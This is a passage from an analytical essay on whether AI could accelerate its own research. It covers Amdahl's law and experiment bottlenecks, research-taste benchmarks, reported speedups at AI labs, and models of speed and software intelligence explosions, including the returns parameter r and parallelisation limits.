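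Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If NormalCorp spends half its time waiting, a project would take 25.5 times as long if its thinking were 50 times slower, but would go only 1.96 times as fast if its thinking were 50 times as fast. So it is consistent to believe both that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would gain little.

The proponents reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. The aliens could wrongly argue that thinking at human speed wouldn't help them much. But if they looked at how they use their time, they would find that they spend 98% of it thinking and, applying Amdahl's law, would correctly predict a large gain. The proponents accept that this kind of analysis could distinguish our situation from the aliens', but they doubt that anyone can do it reliably without experiments.

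The symmetry could also break because companies adapt to their constraints. One critic pointed out that AI companies have built their methods around their present mix of staff and chips. SlowCorp couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in its week. If companies had always worked under its constraints, they would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that does most of the routine tuning. That version of SlowCorp would lose less than the thought experiment suggests, although the critic found it very hard to say how much less. Another commenter thought 10 was a more likely figure than 20, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times each.

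The table also favours AutomatedCorp by giving it 50 years, enough time to run 600 month-long experiments in sequence. A real laboratory whose researchers think 50 times as fast would have only one year, enough for 12. The comparison works only if an experiment can spread over 50 times as many chips and finish 50 times sooner, but large training runs can't speed up indefinitely this way.

The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between the early 2010s and 2025, and researchers kept finding good uses for it, so there is no sign that research works only with a narrow range of chips per person. This supports the proponents, and their argument is a good reason not to assume that the gain would be small. But the figure of 20 depends on a guess about SlowCorp and on whether experiments can be shortened along with the thinking.

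### A field without a laboratory

Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting for experiments. Researchers can check a proof by reading it or with a program such as Lean, without training a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of non-stop work for a single agent. If the work didn't divide perfectly and the speedup grew only with the square root of the number of agents, one agent could have done it in about a year.

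A comparison run with fewer agents would show how many the problem needed. The 88 hours may also leave out some of the work of choosing an approach, which is probably the hardest step to divide among thousands of workers. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

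The gain is smaller in sciences that depend on physical experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a lot but it helps less in the laboratory. AI research falls between these fields and mathematics. Its experiments run on computers, so an agent can start one without human help, but they can still occupy expensive chips for days or months.

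### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported large increases in activity, with researchers using agents to write code faster and run more experiments. The company did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

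An update in November showed that the agents' abilities were uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Success at checking training runs can reduce waiting as well as work, because an agent that notices within minutes that a run has failed on a Friday evening can prevent a weekend of wasted computing.

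Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

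Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He had also revealed that agents controlled some of the company's computing power and used it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. The company did not disclose how much of it the agents controlled, and Kavukcuoglu considered full recursive self-improvement still far away, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026).

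These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster, for instance if the remaining problems were getting harder. Companies can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it gives a measured rate.

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and had access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence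 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI's contribution would then be a speedup of about 1.7 times. By Amdahl's law, Anthropic's researchers would have to think and code about six times as fast to achieve this if they used to spend half their time waiting, but only just over twice as fast if they used to spend a quarter of it waiting.

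A factor of six seems too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a factor of four is very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as making employees four times as fast at everything. So either waiting took up much less than half the time, or AI has also reduced the waiting. This inference is rough because benchmark scores don't directly measure the speed of research.

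METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as one of the report's central findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding gives some support to those who expect the acceleration to continue, but the effect of Amdahl's law might not be noticeable yet at a speedup of two. In the earlier example, where waiting starts at a tenth of the time, it takes up only a fifth once research has doubled in speed.

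### Choosing better experiments

Good thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by making some of them unnecessary. Suppose a model has got worse for one of ten possible reasons, and each takes a day of computing to test. Finding the right one by testing them in random order takes 5.5 days on average. A researcher who can rule out five by studying the existing results needs an average of three days.

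Researchers call this skill "taste". *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. In the formula for Amdahl's law, a multiplier of *m* divides the waiting time, so the speedup becomes

1 / (*w*/*m* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this multiplier on eight open-ended AI research tasks, which included selecting training data and modelling human preferences. To separate taste from coding ability, they split the work between two agents:

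1. The model under test describes an experiment in words. It can't run any experiments itself.
2. A coding agent, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs it on a single H100.
3. The model under test reads the results and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first, and the best solution gets a score on data that the model hasn't seen.

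Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at leading laboratories, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 in salary and computing for an expert. The multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models have quickly become better at reaching a good solution early, but the quality of their final solutions, relative to the experts', has kept doubling only every 14.6 months.

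Combining a multiplier of 2.3 with 30-fold faster thinking shows why taste matters:

| Share of time spent waiting | Faster thinking only | Better experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.06 | 13.6 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, instant thinking alone could at most double its speed. Better experiments alone would save less time than faster thinking alone. But once thinking is fast, nearly all the remaining time is waiting, so the speedup from better experiments applies to almost the whole project.

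Faster thinking can also improve research taste by letting a model think more between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the standard version at its highest reasoning setting, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Writing 200,000 tokens takes about an hour at 54 tokens a second but less than five minutes at 750, so a faster model could think this much without leaving the chips idle for long.

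Models can also avoid running some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until around October 2030. They still need to run most experiments whose results matter.

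The 2.3 figure comes from conditions that suit a model well, since every task had a quick, reliable score and no experiment needed more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the model because they had not faced this harder version. But leading laboratories often have to build their own measures of progress, as the model did here.

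Models also made some mistakes that the best experts avoided. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing important changed, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. At the scale of a large training run, acting on a false gain could waste more compute than good taste had saved.

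TasteVal also doesn't test how well participants choose a problem, since each was given one. *TastyBench* distinguishes choosing a problem from "tactical taste", which it compares to choosing how to climb a mountain after someone has picked the mountain. At OpenAI, people still choose most of the problems. A multiplier on experiments helps little if the experiments answer the wrong question, and none of these tests measures how well models would choose the question.

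Finally, the models found no fundamentally new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions, and every component already existed in the literature, as did every component of the experts' solutions. Most of the better solutions, from both models and experts, combined known techniques. Genewein and colleagues write that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs. If that continues, a model that is good at combining and testing known ideas could speed up a large part of AI research without inventing new methods.

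## Whether faster research would feed on itself

If AI doubles the speed of research and nothing else changes, progress runs at twice its old pace. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to shorten the wait for the next one. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would work this way, through machines that get better at designing machines. Other writers have described a simpler loop that needs no gain in intelligence, only faster computers.

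### The speed explosion

Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, with first discussing this kind of growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. They call it hyperbolic: the growth rate rises with the quantity that grows, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs do the research and run on the computers they improve, they still need two years of their own time for each doubling, but after the first doubling, two years of their time take only one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, and so on. The total is

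2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

The tenth doubling would come about 34 hours before the four years were up. The AIs would then think 1,024 times as fast as at the start and have 17 hours to design, make and install the next generation of computers. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion and considered what would happen if the two occurred together.

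The need to make chips breaks the pattern. A silicon wafer spends months in a factory however fast its designers think, because machinery and chemistry set the pace there. Suppose that 18 months of each two-year cycle are thinking and six are manufacturing time that stays fixed. The intervals are then 2 years, 1.25, 0.88, 0.69 and so on, approaching six months. Ten doublings take eight years instead of just under four. Computers would eventually improve four times as fast as before, but this is ordinary exponential growth, not a runaway. Hutter expects the AIs to design better factory machines too, which would shorten the six months, though someone would have to build those machines first.

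Physics also sets limits, which Hutter thinks will probably rule out infinite speed. But he adds that today's computers are so far from those limits that the world could change enormously before they reach them.

The loop also depends on new hardware making each AI think faster, but much of the recent gain in hardware has been in how much work it can do in parallel. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the memory bandwidth raised the top speed of a single answer by only about 31%. If each generation of chips did no more than that, each interval would be 24% shorter than the last instead of 50%, and the intervals would add up to about eight and a half years. The new chips could also run more copies, but how much those would help depends on how well research can be divided among them.

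Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and thought it absurd that they would still need a year and a half to produce their next generation of hardware. He seems right that they would find ways to shorten the cycle. But a speed explosion requires the cycle to keep shrinking, and his example shows only that it would be shorter than it is today.

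### More speed without more intelligence

Hutter, a computer scientist who later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, argued that even a speed explosion might not make anyone more intelligent. If computers sped up a whole simulated society together with its surroundings, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If the extra computing power were used to add members instead, each member would be as intelligent as before. The group might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

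The case closest to AI research is a fast thinker in a slow world, such as an automated laboratory that waits a week for each experiment. Such a thinker can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information per hour of its own time. Hutter suspected that anyone can do only so much with a limited amount of information.

Some problems also have a best possible answer. Once a player has a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, more speed only produces the same moves sooner. The real world is far more complex, and Hutter saw no good reason to think that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence. But he noted that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, so speed can't fully explain the difference.

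Language models blur the distinction between speed and intelligence, because a faster model can do more reasoning in the same time, and more reasoning often gives better answers. The gains are limited, however. Hutter accepted that many algorithms improve with more computing power, but pointed out that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible result.

He also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved. Most of the current debate is about this case.

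### The software version

Better algorithms avoid the delays of chip-making, because a company can use them on the chips it already has. Eth and Davidson call a runaway loop of such improvements a software intelligence explosion. By "software" they mean everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the programs around a model.

They illustrate it with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Enough papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run twice as many researchers. But the easy ideas go first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. Everything depends on how many more:

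| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of the workforce requires three times as many papers as the last, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. With a first doubling of two months, the whole infinite series would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

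The returns parameter, *r*, expresses this in one number. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where cumulative effort means all the work anyone has ever done in the field. One doubling of software therefore multiplies the effort needed by 2^(1/*r*). Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is exactly 1, this factor is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down. In the imaginary laboratory, *r* is about 0.63 when the papers triple and 1.71 when they rise by half.

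Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes 32 times better in about 300 days, a gain Eth and Davidson compare to a recent year of AI progress, including the contributions of hardware and spending. With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The same 32-fold improvement takes 73 days, and progress is still accelerating.

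### Estimating the returns

Nobody can measure *r* directly for a laboratory run by AIs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started with image recognition, which has the best data. There, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then made a series of adjustments for Forethought, the research group that published both this paper and Eth and Davidson's:

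| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition data) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

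The result is only slightly above 1, and several of the steps are educated guesses. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assumed that each doubling of training efficiency was worth two doublings of software. If it were worth only 1.5, the result would be about 0.9 and progress would slow down. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the result, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

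It is also uncertain how much progress depends on growing hardware. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would miss some of the gains that past researchers got as their hardware grew. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the feedback loop. He expects the effect to be small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

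Past gains may also have come largely from better data rather than clever algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold at the scale of leading models. If it does, the strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on whether AI can keep producing better data.

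### Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AIs that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company's chips stay the same, and the AIs work only on software. The main inputs are these:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
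| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Extra doublings of pace for each doubling of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup in research is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in total thinking. In the simple economic formula that Davidson and Houlden use, 30-fold speed makes research only 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, because the computing power for experiments is fixed. Having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, because they also get in each other's way. Serial speed therefore contributes more than parallel scale at the start of the process, and together they give a factor of 15. Surveys of AI researchers suggested values between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

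They also refine the formula so that each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, and *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits. This makes the acceleration much gentler. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling is 11% shorter than the last under the simple formula, but only 3% shorter under the refined one. If every input has its median value, the pace rises by about 16% over the first eight doublings, which take roughly three months, and then starts to fall.

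The simulation's main results are a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. A year of progress means a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

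This makes it possible to check how much of the result comes from feedback. If the initial speedup simply stayed constant, with no acceleration or slowdown, its assumed range alone would give these probabilities:

| Progress | Period | Full model | Constant speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
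| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Feedback matters a great deal for short bursts, but over a full year it hardly changes the odds, because the cases in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it fades. The model's best-known numbers are therefore mostly estimates of how much 30 fast AIs per researcher would help on the first day, not evidence that research would feed on itself.

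The least certain input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated researchers would need about 10,000 times as much computation for training as a person uses in 30 years of learning. They guess that a learning system could improve on the brain by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, for example by practising only relevant material. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

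It also assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the formula, thinking a million times as fast makes research a thousand times as fast on the same chips. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, waiting time limits the speed of research no matter how much thinking is done. The difference between the two matters more at very high speeds than at the start. The need to train each new generation of AI from scratch makes little difference in the model, because the AIs can use some of their improvements to shorten training runs. When Davidson and Houlden included this retraining, the probabilities changed by at most two percentage points.

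Some of their other assumptions make the forecast too slow. The number of chips would probably keep growing, and the simulation leaves that out.

### When the work can't be divided

In Forethought's model, doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. The factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

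Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once. The limit rises as people and AIs invent better ways to divide work and put the results back together, which he calls parallelization technology. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, effective research is whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the amount that current methods can absorb. There are three cases:

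1. The limit rises at least as fast as research effort. It then makes no difference, and the usual estimates of *r* apply.
2. It rises faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

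In the imaginary laboratory, the explosion takes eight months if the number of papers needed rises by half each time and the workforce doubles. If the laboratory could use only 1.7 times as many researchers after each doubling, each step would take 88% as long as the last, and the explosion would take 17 months. If it could use only 1.5 times as many, every doubling would take two months.

Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. More chips allow more training runs but don't shorten each one, and researchers have to coordinate their work. AIs should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. He expects automation to raise the limit sharply, but only once. However, copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics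 than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Greater serial speed largely avoids this problem, but most forecasts expect growth mainly in the number of AIs. In an example that Davidson and Houlden take from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, six years of AI progress turn 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million AIs that are more capable and think at 120 times human speed. The number of AIs grows a thousandfold while their speed only quadruples. If Trammell is right, much of that growth might be useless at first.

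Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

### Hanson and Thorstad

The economist Robin Hanson expects growth to speed up enormously but doubts that this would happen inside one project. Hutter quotes his estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years in the industrial era. If machine intelligence brought a similar change, Hanson argued, the economy might double every month or every week. But in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he maintained that progress consists of many small innovations that different firms make and pass on to each other, so a single AI would struggle to outrun everyone else.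 Yudkowsky answered that an AI can improve what does the improving, which no firm or economy has been able to do.

Recent experience partly supports each of them. Gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small improvements, as Hanson would expect, and the lead has passed from one company to another. But a handful of companies own most of the chips for large training runs and keep their best methods secret, so innovations spread less freely than he assumes.

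The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that acceleration would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that good ideas become harder to find, that any fast-growing process runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect growth in any finite system to follow an S-curve, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin for automated AI research.

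The models already account for part of Thorstad's case. The returns parameter reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and Forethought's simulation includes a ceiling on software. An explosion also doesn't have to last to be dangerous or transformative. With *r* = 3, software becomes 32 times better in 73 days, even if progress then stops. The disagreement is therefore about how far the process would go. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue for at least several factors of ten, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that it would get past the first factor of ten.

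The point about steady gains is harder to assess because it depends on how capability is measured. Effective computing power has grown about tenfold a year, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by a roughly constant number of points each year. That looks like Thorstad's pattern. But the length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially over the same period. The feedback loop depends on how much more research an AI can do, and neither measure captures that directly.

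### Would the advantages arrive all at once?

The lists of machine advantages suggest that AI might jump far past people as soon as it catches up with them. An AI that can't choose good research problems can't replace a researcher, however fast it is, but by the time it learns to, it will already be fast, tireless and easy to copy. Eth and Davidson likewise argue that by the time AIs match expert researchers at the tasks hardest to automate, they should be well ahead on many others, so their total output would exceed that of people from the start.

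The opposing view is that laboratories use AI's abilities as they appear, without waiting for a system that can do all of a researcher's work. They already run many copies of models that write code quickly, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is speeding up progress. Gains already made this way can't arrive again once such a system exists. Until then, AI's weakest ability limits the pace of research, because work piles up wherever people still have to do it.

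A simple calculation shows how these two views fit together. If AI does a share *a* of research tasks with negligible human effort, people can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much human effort as before. The factor is 2 when AI does half of the tasks, 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The gain starts long before full automation, but most of it comes near the end. How sudden this would feel depends on how long the last few percent take to automate, which the calculation does not determine.

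Serial speed is the advantage most likely to arrive late. As long as each cycle of research includes a human decision, it can't run much faster than people can read and think, and it also has to wait for them to be at work. Running many copies helps even under this limit, because many cycles can wait for people at the same time. The benefit of serial speed may still arrive gradually, since a laboratory can let its agents work alone for an hour at first, then for a day, then for a week.

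The available measurements look gradual. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's figures, reports that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and twice that share in October, which is rapid growth but not a jump. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version of their model in which the speedup builds up over about five years, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

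None of these models includes exact arithmetic or self-inspection as an input. Eth and Davidson list other advantages of automated researchers: they can copy themselves after agreeing on a plan, return to saved backups, work around the clock and run faster on the most important tasks. Better checking of numbers could add slightly to the initial speedup. If it prevented one wasted experiment in 20, research would get a one-time speedup of about 5%, and *r* would stay the same. Self-inspection could matter more, although no system has shown that it understands its own weights. An AI that did might find improvements that would otherwise become increasingly hard to find, which would raise *r*.

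### What the trends show

Until recently, outsiders had little data on progress inside the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after the main stage of training, so lower is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

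The Epoch Capabilities Index shows an earlier and smaller change. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

| Measure | Slower rate | Faster rate | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 7.1 | February 2026 |
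| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 | September 2024 |

The two measures can disagree because they cover different parts of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR hypothesizes that the measures also disagree because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which the loss doesn't measure, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

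A trend can change suddenly without feedback. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's loss began falling faster because the company, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published figures fit this explanation quite well. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At the slower fitted rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. So progress was also fast before the slow period, even though AI contributed very little to research then. The factor of seven therefore partly reflects how slow the middle years were.

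The index has a similar alternative explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, one might instead expect the industry's best score to have accelerated twice. This weakens METR's tentative conclusion that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but doesn't refute it, because METR also had internal evidence.

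Epoch AI found a further sign that training methods matter. One of the four capability measures it examined showed no acceleration. That measure uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. A general speedup in research would more likely have shown up there too.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 later reported a record score of 174 on the index for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. One or two models are too few to show whether this is a lasting change.

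*r* can't be inferred from any of these trends, because it describes what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, and the companies have been adding chips, staff and money all along. The size of an acceleration also depends on the scale, since a straight line on the index could go with steady, rising or falling gains in research ability. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a bend between them, which can't distinguish a loop with returns above 1, where each step would take less time than the last, from a single lasting improvement that would raise the pace once.

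METR's study of Anthropic bears more directly on feedback, because it estimates how much AI contributed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the first step, since moderate gains on the index brought a large increase in useful labour. A roughly twofold speedup without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks in the second step, but a bottleneck could still appear later. The third step also looks somewhat stronger, because some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning.

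Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards is moderately more likely. The two judgements rest on different evidence. Models can become good enough to do all of the research without the returns ever exceeding 1. The company would then get one large speedup, followed by a gradual slowdown.
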